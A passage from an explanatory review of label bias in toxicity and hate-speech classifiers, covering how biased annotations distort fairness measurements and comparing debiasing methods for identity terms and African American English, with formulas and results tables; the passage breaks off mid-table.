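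Individual votes contain more information than the majority label and might help separate misread AAE from abuse, although subtle abuse splits votes too.

### Testing against biased labels

Developers usually set aside part of the same dataset for testing, so the test labels share the bias. In the constructed example, the classifier that copies the labels agrees with 100% of the AAE test labels. The perfect classifier agrees with only 70% and appears to miss 37.5% of toxic tweets. Anyone choosing by test score would discard the perfect classifier and couldn't tell it apart from the one that clears 30 toxic tweets, which also scores 70%.

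The same doubt applies to *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* and *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, whose training experiments use test labels from existing crowdsourced datasets.

Jiang and Nachum's results on real data are also hard to interpret for this reason. On census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, requiring equal prediction rates raised the error from 14.15% to 16.51%. If the recorded labels are biased, a successful correction should raise the error measured against them, but so would a harmful one.

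Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, calculated how far off such measurements can be. They studied tools that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. These tools learn from arrests, and some people who reoffend are never arrested. The harmless tweets that annotators mark toxic are hidden in a similar way. Let N be the share of a group's tweets with a non-toxic label, F the share that have a non-toxic label and that the classifier flags, and α the share that are harmless but have a toxic label. Applied to toxicity, their bounds are

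F / (N + α) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ (F + α) / (N + α).

For example, if 500 of 1,000 AAE tweets are labelled non-toxic and a classifier flags 50 of those 500, the recorded false positive rate is 10%. If annotators mislabelled 50 other harmless tweets as toxic, the true rate is between 9% and 18%. It is 18% if the classifier flags all 50 mislabelled tweets, which is likely when it has learned the recorded labels well.

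Fogliato and colleagues applied their bounds to COMPAS, a commercial risk score that had sparked a public dispute about racial bias. The score had passed a test of calibration, which checks whether Black and white defendants with the same score are rearrested at the same rate. If as few as 20 white reoffenders had escaped arrest, all of them at risk level 8 out of 10, the score would fail the test. This worst case doesn't show that COMPAS is miscalibrated, but it does show that the recorded data aren't enough to tell whether it is.

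*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews et al., 2024) extended the analysis to 14 standard fairness datasets and found that even small amounts of bias could make many fairness measurements uninformative. Demographic Parity was the most robust, as expected, because it depends mostly on the classifier's predictions. It is therefore a reliable measure of how often a classifier flags AAE, but it can't show whether the flagged tweets are toxic.

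Fawkes and colleagues also tried the random-flip assumption on the COMPAS data, which here means that hidden cases don't depend on a person's features. The error rate that corresponds to false positives in toxicity detection then had an exact value instead of a range. They warn that unrealistic assumptions like this one give a false sense of security.

Some researchers avoid the problem by adding bias to data they take to be clean, so that they can test against the original labels. Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023) used this approach to compare six methods of correcting labels in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*. The method that reduced discrimination most also lost some accuracy. But they changed labels at random within each group, so a method that does well in their test might still fail on labels from annotators who react to particular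 words.

### What has to come from outside

The recorded labels are compatible with many sets of intended labels, so a correction needs more information to identify the right set. If flips are random within a dialect, it may be enough to know how the true toxicity rates of the two dialects compare. If flips depend on the words in a text, the developer needs to know which words, or needs separate evidence of whether the text is harmful.

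In *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026) show how such a sign can work. They start from hiring and lending, where the "desert decision" is the one a person deserved. They use an extra variable that helps predict the deserved decision but has no effect on the bias. For tweets, this variable might be whether the person addressed sent a friendly reply. A friendly reply suggests that the tweet was harmless, and it can't sway annotators who see only the tweet.

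Suppose that annotators mark these shares of otherwise similar tweets non-toxic:

| | Friendly reply | No friendly reply |
|---|---|---|
| AAE | 45% | 30% |
| White-aligned | 90% | 60% |

There are four recorded rates and four unknowns: the true share of harmless tweets with and without a friendly reply, and an error rate for each dialect. Under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions, the only solution is that 90% of tweets with a friendly reply and 60% of those without one are harmless, and that annotators mislabel half of the harmless AAE tweets and make no mistakes on the white-aligned ones.

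Unlike Blum and Stangl's model, this one allows the error rate to vary with the words of the tweet, but its other assumptions are strong. It assumes that annotators never label a toxic AAE tweet harmless or a harmless white-aligned tweet toxic. It also assumes that some harmless tweets of every kind keep their correct label, which rules out the constructed example. Finally, it assumes that the same text is equally toxic from a speaker of either dialect, which is false for reclaimed slurs.

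Using a sample of trustworthy labels requires fewer assumptions. In the constructed example, a developer could ask AAE speakers to relabel 20 of the 80 tweets marked toxic. On average, they would find seven or eight harmless tweets, all containing the marker, which would suggest checking the other tweets that contain it.

Checking a finished classifier takes more work. A developer needs roughly 140 tweets known to be harmless to measure a false positive rate of about 10% to within five points. Halevy and colleagues' Davidson test data has only about a dozen, so the true rate could be 20% even if the classifier flagged none of them.

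The new labels also have to follow the intended definition, or the developer has only replaced one set of biases with another. That may be impossible for some tweets with reclaimed slurs, because Chance and colleagues' annotators agreed too little to settle on a single corrected label.

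## Training experiments on identity terms

Changes to training work best against a bias tied to a short list of known words. If a classifier scores "I am a gay man" as toxic, a developer can identify the word responsible and find every comment that contains it. The developer also knows, without asking annotators, that the sentence is harmless.

### Adding harmless text

Dixon and colleagues, who reported the "gay man" problem, attributed it to a shortage of harmless comments containing certain words. They listed 51 identity terms and compared each term's frequency in toxic comments with its frequency in their Wikipedia data as a whole. "Queer" was five times as common in the toxic comments and "homosexual" four times, while "bisexual" was less common there. Toxic comments tend to be short, so the team checked the balance separately for comments of different lengths.

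For the worst-affected terms, they added harmless text until the toxic share at each text length matched that of the whole dataset. They took this text from Wikipedia articles and assumed it was non-toxic. When they had 1,000 of the additions labelled, 99.5% were non-toxic. They added 4,620 texts to 127,820 comments, and trained a control classifier with 4,620 randomly chosen article texts instead.

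The test set had 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by putting identity terms into templates. For each term, the team took the difference between its false positive rate and the overall rate, then added up the differences. The total fell by 29% for the debiased model, from 74.13 to 52.94, and rose slightly for the control, to 77.72. Differences for 51 terms can't add up to more than 51, so the totals presumably cover all ten training runs of each model. Debiasing hardly changed overall quality. The AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random non-toxic one, went from 0.960 to 0.959.

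The method adds texts that are treated as harmless because of where they come from. They provide a small amount of evidence beyond the recorded labels, and nearly all of it is correct. But if annotators wrongly marked some comments about gay people as toxic, those comments stay in the data with the same labels, and the added texts only outnumber them.

*Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) takes balancing much further, using about 364,000 synthetic posts in which no target group is correlated with any kind of expression. Training on these posts helped models generalise without worsening their performance on the original kind of data.

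### Swapping one term for another

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, looked at pairs of sentences instead of error rates. Their baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. They define the counterfactual token fairness gap of a text x as

gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all swapped copies x′,

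where f is the classifier's score and each copy replaces one identity term with another. For these two sentences alone, the gap is 0.96. The gap of a dataset is the average over its texts.

They compared three ways to reduce it. Blindness replaces every identity term with the same placeholder, so the classifier can tell that a comment names a group but not which one. Counterfactual augmentation adds swapped copies of the training comments and gives each copy the label of its original. Counterfactual logit pairing leaves the comments alone and adds a penalty to the training loss:

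total loss = Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|.

J is the ordinary loss, which depends on the recorded label y. The logit g(x) is the score on a log-odds scale, log[f(x) / (1 − f(x))], and x′ is one randomly swapped copy. The developer chooses λ, and a larger value forces the two scores closer together.

Garg and colleagues trained small neural networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments, ten times for each method. They used 35 identity terms in training and held back 12 others to test whether the effect carried over to new words. They measured the gap on non-toxic comments from another forum that were at most ten words long, and on non-toxic template sentences.

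| Method | Comments, training terms | Templates, training terms | Comments, held-out terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.140 | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.226 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.084 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.076 |

Logit pairing nearly eliminates the gap for words on the list. Augmentation barely reduces the gap on real comments and increases it on the templates. For words not on the list, even the strongest penalty only lowers the gap from 0.091 to 0.076, so a developer can't expect much protection for a group whose name is missing.

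A gap of zero can hide details that appear in the scores for individual sentences. Garg's team scored "Some people are …" with five endings, one of which, "Christian", was a held-out term.

| Method | "gay" | "straight" | "Muslim" | "Jewish" | "Christian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Blindness | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
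| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the baseline wrongly flags one of these sentences and the blind classifier flags four. The blind classifier has no gap on the training terms because it gives them all the same poor treatment. Logit pairing also raises the score for "straight", from 0.02 to 0.14, but it classifies every sentence correctly.

All the methods had an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964. This is weak evidence that they do no harm, because most comments don't mention an identity group. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026), for example, used a test sample of 20,000 news comments, of which 18,217 mention no identity group. The AUC could stay nearly the same even if a classifier got much worse at judging the comments that do mention one.

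### When a swap should change the answer

"That's so gay" is a common insult, but "That's so straight" isn't. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals, because the two texts deserve different labels. A swap can also make a harmless comment toxic, for example by turning "black power" into "white power". Augmentation gives the swapped text the original's label, which is wrong for these pairs even if annotators labelled the original correctly.

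The team expected most of these pairs to start from toxic comments, since a stereotype about one group usually makes no sense when applied to another. They therefore applied the penalty only to comments labelled non-toxic. With λ = 1, it also reduced the gap on toxic comments, from 0.241 to 0.029. A network stores each word as a list of numbers, and the penalty had made these lists nearly alike for all the identity terms, so the network couldn't easily distinguish the terms in toxic comments either.

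However, with λ = 5, the classifier missed 83 toxic comments with identity terms that the baseline had caught, and caught only 20 that the baseline had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterfactual, compared with none of the 20.

Asymmetry therefore accounts for only about a third of the new misses. Many of the other 56 may have been borderline comments that the baseline flagged partly because they named a group. Some may not have been toxic, since the count relies on recorded labels.

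The classifier also became less consistent in protecting people under attack, as the average difference between identity terms in the share of toxic comments caught rose from 8.2 to 11.2 points. It treated people who mention their identity more consistently, with the average difference in the share of non-toxic comments cleared falling from 8.4 to 4.1 points.

### What happens to a mislabelled comment

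Suppose annotators marked "My gay cousin is visiting" as toxic. Augmentation adds "My straight cousin is visiting" and copies the toxic label. A classifier that scored the two sentences at 0.9 and 0.1 before augmentation learns to give both a high score. The gap between the scores falls from 0.8 to almost zero, but the classifier now flags two harmless sentences instead of one.

Logit pairing doesn't copy the label, but its penalty is zero whenever the two scores are equal, even if both are wrong. The table shows the loss from this comment with λ = 1.

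| Score, "gay" | Score, "straight" | Penalty | Total loss if labelled toxic | Total loss if labelled non-toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.39 | 4.50 | 6.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.30 | 0.11 |

The penalty rules out the first row, and the label then determines the choice among the other three. With the mistaken label, training moves both scores towards 0.9.

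The methods can help, however, because a classifier learns from many comments. Suppose the data contain 100 harmless comments about gay people and 100 about straight people that are otherwise identical, and annotators mark 60 of the first group and 10 of the second as toxic. Ordinary training gives the two groups scores of 0.6 and 0.1, so a cut-off of 0.5 flags all the comments about gay people. If a strong penalty forces the scores to be equal, the loss is lowest at the pooled share of toxic labels, 70 out of 200 or 0.35, and the classifier correctly flags none of the comments. Full augmentation gives the same result, because it also lets the more accurate labels on comments about straight people offset the labels on comments about gay people.

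The developer supplies the assumption that a swap leaves the intended label unchanged, which is the kind of outside information the theoretical results require. The better labels can then outweigh the worse ones, but they don't always. If annotators mark 95 of the comments about gay people toxic, the pooled share marked toxic is 52.5% and the classifier flags all 200 comments.

The number of comments containing each term also matters. In Dixon and colleagues' data, "gay" is about 17 times as common as "heterosexual". If annotators mark 60% of 1,700 comments containing "gay" as toxic and 10% of 100 comments containing "heterosexual", the pooled share is 57%, and the classifier again flags everything. A longer list of terms helps if annotators label comments about the other groups reliably. Garg's team didn't measure how many of the Wikipedia labels were wrong, so their results don't show how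 often pooling corrects label bias in practice or how often it spreads it.

### Limiting the influence of a word

Deleting identity terms prevents a classifier from reacting to them, but it also makes it harder to distinguish an insult aimed at a group from one aimed at nobody in particular. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues tried to get the classifier to use these terms only together with their context in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020).

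Their method starts by estimating how much a word contributes to the score by itself. It compares the classifier's score with the word present and with the word blanked out, and repeats this while a language model supplies different neighbouring words. The average change is the word's importance, φ(w). Training then minimises

ordinary loss + α Σ φ(w)²,

with the sum running over the identity terms in the text. A term that raises the score in every setting is costly, while one that matters only in certain combinations costs much less.

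Kennedy's team trained BERT on posts from Gab. They tested it on other Gab posts and on 12,500 New York Times articles containing one of 25 identity terms. They assumed the articles contained no hate speech outside quotations.

| Method | F1 on Gab posts | Accuracy on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67.9 | 77.8% |
| BERT, identity terms deleted | 63.4 | 89.8% |
| BERT with penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2% |
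| BERT with penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1% |

Ordinary BERT flagged over a fifth of the news articles as hate speech. The stronger penalty cut this to a tenth of the articles, about the same as deletion did, and lowered F1 less than deletion. F1 measures hate detection by combining the share of hateful posts caught with the share of flags that are correct. The differences in F1 between ordinary BERT and the two penalised versions are within the variation between training runs, but the stronger penalty's reduction in flagged news articles is well beyond it.

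The news articles make this a better test than most, because their labels don't depend on annotators' reactions to a post. But they are also easy cases, written in a style unlike Gab's. The penalty made BERT less likely to misclassify news articles as hateful, but apparently no better at recognising harmless posts on Gab, the platform it was trained for. The reported averages imply that the stronger penalty raised false positives on Gab from about 107 to 143, out of 1,214 posts labelled non-hateful.

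The method wouldn't correct the label on the comment about the gay cousin either. If "gay" can't raise the score, training can still fit the toxic label by giving more weight to "cousin" or "visiting". The method also needs a list of words to penalise, which is much harder to write for a dialect.

### Edits that reverse the label

In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested a different kind of augmentation. People edit a hateful or sexist post as little as possible until it is no longer hateful or sexist, or the other way round, and the edited copy gets the opposite label. Unlike Garg's swaps, which train a classifier to ignore identity terms, these edits often train it to rely on them, since the quickest way to make a sexist post harmless may be to remove the word "women".

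Sen and colleagues trained BERT with and without such edits. They tested the resulting models on tweets containing identity terms or gendered words, and on HateCheck, a collection of 3,728 short test cases for hate speech detectors.

| Task and test | False positives, without edits | With edits | Missed hate or sexism, without edits | With edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, tweets | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
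| Sexism, tweets | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |

False positives rose in three of the four tests, and for sexist tweets they more than doubled. The researchers conclude that such edits can serve their purpose of helping classifiers generalise to new data and still cause more false positives on harmless posts that contain identity terms. But the classifiers also missed far less abuse, and a developer could have achieved some of that improvement without the edits by lowering the cut-off, which would also have raised false positives. The study doesn't compare the classifiers at equal miss rates, so it is unclear how much of the increase in false positives comes from a new bias against identity terms and how much from a general tendency to flag more posts.

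The type of edit used in training seems to affect the number of false positives. On HateCheck, classifiers produced the most false positives when trained only on edits to identity or gendered words, and fewer when the training data also included other edits, such as inserting a "not". The hate speech data contained such a mixture, which may be why the classifier trained on it improved on HateCheck and stopped flagging sentences like "I absolutely adore Muslims".

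### Counterfactuals written by language models

Language models can now write the swapped copies and adjust the grammar to fit. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) compared this with simpler methods. They started from 2,649 Dutch posts that mention a social group and generated 15,000 to 49,000 copies with each method. They then trained a Dutch version of BERT on the results and tested it on 17 toxic and 17 harmless phrases, such as "destroy" or "hug" followed by a group's name.

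| Source of the swapped copies | Gap, toxic phrases | Gap, harmless phrases |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Language model, free choice of group | 0.26 | 0.011 |
| Language model, group from a fixed list | 0.32 | 0.001 |
| Swaps that GPT-2 rated at least as likely as the original | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| Swaps within a category, from a dictionary | 0.28 | 0.003 |

Every method almost closed the gap on harmless phrases but roughly doubled or tripled it on toxic ones. The language model's copies were usually more natural Dutch, but they didn't produce a fairer classifier than the often ungrammatical copies chosen with GPT-2. Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic sentences add noise. The language model replaced the colours of a football club with levels of education when it could choose freely. When it was given a list, it changed an idiom for discrediting someone, literally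 "making someone black", into the meaningless "making someone white". Bauer and colleagues also warn that free rewriting can leave a text that no longer fits the label copied from the original. *People Make Better Edits* (2023) had already favoured human editors in its title.

### Asking for equal scores

A developer who uses a large language model as the classifier can ask for equal scores in the prompt. In *When to Invoke*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) give a model several versions of a sentence that differ only in the group named. If its scores vary too much, a second prompt instructs it to judge the meaning without regard to the group and keep all the scores within 0.02 of each other. In their example, scores of 0.88, 0.69 and 0.82 become 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73. With GPT-3.5, the average variance on one dataset fell from over 0.11 to about 0.00007.

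That number is little evidence of fairness, because the prompt also includes an instruction to offset the scores by −0.01, 0 and +0.01 in turn, and the variance of those three offsets is 0.000067. The experiment therefore mostly measured whether the model followed the instruction. Ren and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so their results can't show whether 0.72 is a better score for these sentences than 0.88 or 0.69.

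In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) apply similar penalties to a language model's written answers, using pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. The model is trained on scores from a reward model, which rates answers by what people are likely to prefer. This reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person, so ordinary training increased the differences between groups. All four penalties they tried slowed this increase, but none prevented it. The biased reward model plays much the same role here as biased annotators do in toxicity detection.

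They also had to decide when the two prompts should get the same answer. They sorted the pairs by whether the group should make a difference, should make none, or could acceptably do either. They call these categories "contestable normative claims". Garg made the same kind of decision less openly in the list of swaps.

### Which errors remain

Some commercial systems still have the problem that Dixon's team found. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Google's and Microsoft's moderation services often flagged neutral sentences that named a group, though Perspective API did so less often. Recent language models seem to have a different weakness.

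Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, gave four current models 421 HateCheck templates, each filled in for seven groups. All four had a balanced accuracy above 95%. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. But eight of those 13 errors were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. When the groups were compared on identical templates, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points.

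The larger differences were in missed hate speech. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as a personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, didn't significantly reduce either difference.

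Because HateCheck labels every sentence, Wang and Song can tell which member of a pair the model got wrong, which they couldn't learn from the gap between the scores alone. But some of the labels are disputable. One template is a threat to murder "that woman", and DeepSeek's output included the objection that the threat didn't target her for being a woman. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the group, so this pair may be an asymmetric counterfactual. If so, a penalty that forced the two scores together would make the model mislabel at least one of the sentences.

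## Training experiments on dialect

Swapping or penalising identity terms requires a list of words, and nobody can write such a list for African American English (AAE). Its features include grammar and spelling as well as vocabulary, and each appears in only some tweets. Turning "I saw his ass yesterday" into white-aligned English means replacing "his ass" with "him", which takes more than a one-word swap. Removing swear words isn't enough either, since Harris and colleagues' models still flagged many AAE tweets that had no swear words.

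Developers are also less sure of the right label for a profane tweet in AAE than for a sentence like "I am a gay man", because people disagree about whether such a tweet is harmless. Researchers have therefore mostly estimated the dialect of the whole tweet and tried to stop the classifier from relying on it.

### Hiding the dialect

In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia and co-workers trained a classifier against an opponent. Their system has three parts. An encoder turns a tweet into a list of numbers, a classifier predicts the toxicity label from those numbers, and an adversary tries to guess from the same numbers whether the tweet is in AAE. After ordinary training, the team alternated between two steps. They first trained the adversary to guess better, then adjusted the encoder and the classifier to minimise

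α × (error on the toxicity label) + (1 − α) × (distance of the adversary's guess from 0.5).

A guess of 0.5 means the adversary can't tell the dialects apart. The team set α to 0.05, so nearly all the weight was on hiding the dialect. If this worked perfectly, the classifier couldn't distinguish a harmless AAE tweet from a similar white-aligned one and would give both the same score. The more accurate labels on white-aligned tweets could then outweigh the mistaken labels on AAE tweets, as they can with logit pairing.

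The team measured false positives on the AAE tweets in each dataset, and on 20,000 tweets from Blodgett's AAE collection that they assumed were all harmless. These are the rates for "abusive" (Founta) and "offensive" (Davidson):

| Training data | Test tweets | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | AAE tweets in Founta | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta | Blodgett's AAE tweets | 16.4% | 14.3% |
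| Davidson | AAE tweets in Davidson | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Davidson | Blodgett's AAE tweets | 23.7% | 24.3% |

Accuracy on the recorded labels fell by about one point on both datasets. The new Founta classifier correctly labeled as non-toxic a tweet whose author described being "dirty as hell bruh" and needing a shower.

The researchers blame the Davidson result on the test data. Annotators had labelled 97% of its AAE tweets toxic, leaving only 49 harmless ones on which the method could show an improvement. If the percentages are based on those 49, the rise from 38.3% to 42.6% is about two tweets. But the small sample can't explain the last row of the table, where the adversarial classifier flagged about 130 more of 20,000 tweets. The training data probably had the same imbalance, so the classifier was trained on very few AAE tweets labelled harmless.

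Predicting these labels also limits how well any method can hide the dialect. Halevy and colleagues counted about 23% of the tweets labelled toxic in the Davidson dataset as AAE, compared with 2% of those labelled non-toxic. An adversary that can work out the label can therefore guess the dialect fairly well. Xia's team encountered this limit in practice. The adversary's accuracy fell by only 2 to 10 points, and the toxicity classifier's accuracy collapsed when training continued past six to eight rounds.

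The improvement on Founta is real but hard to interpret, because the paper gives no false positive rates for white-aligned tweets. A classifier that had become less likely to flag tweets in general would also flag fewer AAE tweets, and the gap between the dialects might not have changed.

### Reweighting tweets by their phrases

A different approach doesn't use dialect in training at all. Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020), in *Hate speech detection and racial bias mitigation in social media*, looked for two-word phrases that nearly always come with one label, and gave each training tweet a weight that weakens the connection. For a phrase w and a label c, they computed

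b(w, c) = weighted number of tweets with w and label c / weighted number of tweets with w.

They then chose weights that make the largest b for each phrase as small as possible, with a penalty on large weights. Suppose 100 tweets contain a phrase, and annotators labelled 90 of them "offensive" and 10 "neither". Counting each of those 10 tweets nine times reduces the offensive share to 50%. The method amplifies the labels of a dissenting minority, which is useful if the minority is right. If annotators had labelled all 100 tweets "offensive", the share would be 100% whatever the weights.

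The team trained BERT with and without the weights on the Davidson dataset and on Waseem and Hovy's, then ran the classifiers on 10,000 AAE-aligned and 10,000 white-aligned tweets. The table shows the average probability the classifiers gave each label, with ratios calculated from unrounded figures.

| Label | AAE, before | White-aligned, before | Ratio | AAE, after | White-aligned, after | Ratio |
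|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, "offensive" | 36.0% | 14.3% | 2.5 | 19.3% | 10.6% | 1.8 |
| Davidson, "hate" | 5.8% | 2.6% | 2.2 | 4.3% | 3.1% | 1.4 |
| Waseem and Hovy, "racism" | 4.9% | 0.5% | 10.6 | 2.8% | 0.7% | 3.7 |
| Waseem and Hovy, "sexism" | 16.2% | 5.5% | 2.9 | 23.5% | 9.2% | 2.6 |

The gap between the dialects for "offensive" fell from about 22 points to 9. F1 on the Davidson test data dropped from 91 to 86, though some of the drop may only reflect disagreement with biased labels. The method can also go wrong, as the average probability of "sexism" rose for both dialects.

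The "racism" row is odd, because the racist tweets in that dataset are mostly about Muslims, and according to Halevy and colleagues a single user wrote 99% of them. Annotators' reactions to AAE can hardly explain why the classifier labels it as racist. Davidson and colleagues' word-counting classifier, trained on the same dataset, didn't show this pattern. Mozafari and colleagues suspect that some of the bias came from the general text on which Google had trained BERT. Relabeling the tweets wouldn't necessarily remove such bias.

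### A second classifier for AAE

Halevy and colleagues compared three remedies, all built on BERT. The first was Kennedy's penalty on the influence of particular words, which they applied to reclaimed slurs and to AAE constructions with "ass". They tested the full penalty and a simpler version that blanks out a word without varying its neighbours. The second, MinDiff, penalises a classifier when its scores for harmless AAE tweets are distributed differently from its scores for other harmless tweets.

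The third was an ensemble of two classifiers that the team designed themselves. An ordinary classifier labels every tweet. If it flags a tweet that the dialect estimator counts as AAE, a specialised classifier's label replaces the first. To build the specialised classifier, the team trained BERT to predict missing words in Blodgett's AAE tweets, then trained it on the AAE tweets in the toxicity data. They hoped it would label tweets like a primed annotator, since its training had included a lot of ordinary AAE.

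The specialist sees only tweets that the first classifier has already flagged, so it can clear them but can't flag any new ones. It also learns from the same recorded labels as the first classifier. In the team's largest collection, which merges four Twitter datasets, 94% of the AAE tweets have a toxic label. These are the results on that collection, averaged over ten training runs:

| Method | Accuracy | False positives, AAE | Missed toxic tweets, AAE | AAE flag rate relative to others |
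|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.5% | 30.0% | 0.8% | 2.85 |
| Word penalty, simple form | 91.1% | 39.2% | 0.9% | 2.86 |
| Word penalty, full form | 91.1% | 31.9% | 1.0% | 2.84 |
| MinDiff | 63.2% | 36.2% | 63.7% | 0.41 |
| Ensemble | 91.4% | 27.7% | 1.6% | 2.78 |

MinDiff flagged 36% of the AAE tweets labelled non-toxic and 36% of those labelled toxic, so on average it did not distinguish between the two. Its results varied enormously between runs, and it may have flagged nearly every tweet in some and almost none in others. The word penalty increased false positives on AAE here, although it had slightly reduced them on the Founta data alone.

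The ensemble did best, but it hardly changed how much more often AAE tweets are flagged than other tweets. On the Founta data, it lowered the false positive rate on AAE tweets from 22.9% to 18.3%. The test portion had only 17 AAE tweets labelled non-toxic, so that drop amounts to less than one tweet per run.

Because the researchers knew they had too few such tweets, they also looked at tweets labeled toxic that the ensemble classified as non-toxic. They argue that a rise in "missed" toxic AAE tweets can be a good sign, because it may mean that the classifier has stopped copying the annotators' mistakes. To check, they read the 17 AAE tweets from one run where the ensemble's prediction differed from the recorded label. Annotators had labeled ten of them toxic and the ensemble had not. The researchers judged three of those ten toxic, two unclear and five harmless, including one about eating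 cottage cheese three times a day in the ghetto.

So about half of these disagreements were corrections. The three toxic tweets point to a risk specific to this design, because they went to the specialist only after the dialect estimator wrongly classified them as AAE. One told Haitians to kill themselves, and another mocked a Black reverend in what looks like imitation AAE. Abusers could make this system less likely to flag their posts by mimicking the dialect. The ensemble also requires a platform to estimate the dialect of live posts, whereas the other methods need the estimator only during training or not at all. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* warns that detecting dialect can amount to detecting race, which raises ethical problems.

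The ensemble overcorrected when the team trained it to detect only hate speech. It missed 80% of the AAE tweets labelled hateful, while ordinary BERT missed 52%. Some of those labels may also be wrong, but the team didn't find out how many. If some of the missed tweets are in fact hateful, the people they target would have less protection.

Halevy's team conclude that changes to training alone can't fix the data, and that relabelling or a new dataset is essential. The problem is probably larger than their 17 tweets show, because disagreements between the annotators and the ensemble don't include harmless tweets that both labelled toxic.

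### Correcting the model and correcting the labels

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) tests both kinds of correction on the same data. Zhou, Sap and co-workers used the 86,000 tweets in the Founta dataset that aren't labelled spam, 32,000 of which are labelled toxic. Their classifier was RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT.

One method trains the classifier alongside a small model that sees only the tweet's estimated dialect. Training fits the product of the two models' predictions to the recorded label:

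combined probability ∝ p(label | text) × b(label | dialect)^g,

where p comes from the classifier, b from the dialect-only model, and g is a learned measure of how far to trust b on this tweet. Suppose the dialect-only model gives an AAE tweet an 80% chance of being toxic, g is 1 and the classifier is undecided at 50%. The combined probability is then 80%. A toxic label on this tweet gives the classifier little reason to move, because the dialect already accounts for most of it. After training, the developer discards the dialect-only model and keeps the classifier, which has ideally learned only what dialect doesn't explain.

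The other changes to training filter the data without requiring anyone to specify the bias. AFLite repeatedly trains simple classifiers on parts of the dataset and removes the tweets that most of them get right, on the theory that such easy tweets can probably be classified from a superficial cue. DataMaps sorts the tweets into easy, ambiguous and hard, based on how a large classifier's confidence in each recorded label changes during training. Zhou's team kept a third of the data each time, with the original proportion of toxic labels, and included a random third for comparison.

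A filter that keeps the tweets that are hard to learn will also keep isolated labeling mistakes, since those are hard to learn. It will tend to remove mistakes that annotators make consistently, such as marking everything with "ass" as abusive, because a consistent pattern is easy to learn.

### Relabelling by translation

To correct the labels, the team reasoned that a tweet in AAE and its white-aligned translation should have the same toxicity label. They had no translators, so they used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to translate the AAE tweets. They gave it four example pairs from a linguist's study of AAE, including "I saw his ass yesterday" and "I saw him yesterday".

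The team used two classifiers to rate the translations, one trained on the original tweets and one on the translated ones. If an AAE tweet had a toxic label but either classifier rated its translation non-toxic, the team changed the label to non-toxic. This changed 954 of 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets, or 12%. One of the changed tweets complains about bad texters and warns them not to be mad "if I forget about yo ass". The translation replaces "yo ass" with "you".

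They then trained RoBERTa on the original tweets with the changed labels. They tested all the classifiers on held-out Founta tweets and on 12,000 tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey.

| Training | F1 | False positives, AAE | Black authors flagged | White authors flagged | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 92.3 | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 5.4 |
| With dialect-only model | 92.3 | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 5.1 |
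| Random third | 92.2 | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 5.0 |
| AFLite | 91.9 | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% | 4.3 |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 92.5 | 16.0% | 12.2% | 6.8% | 5.4 |
| DataMaps, hard | 92.6 | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 5.3 |
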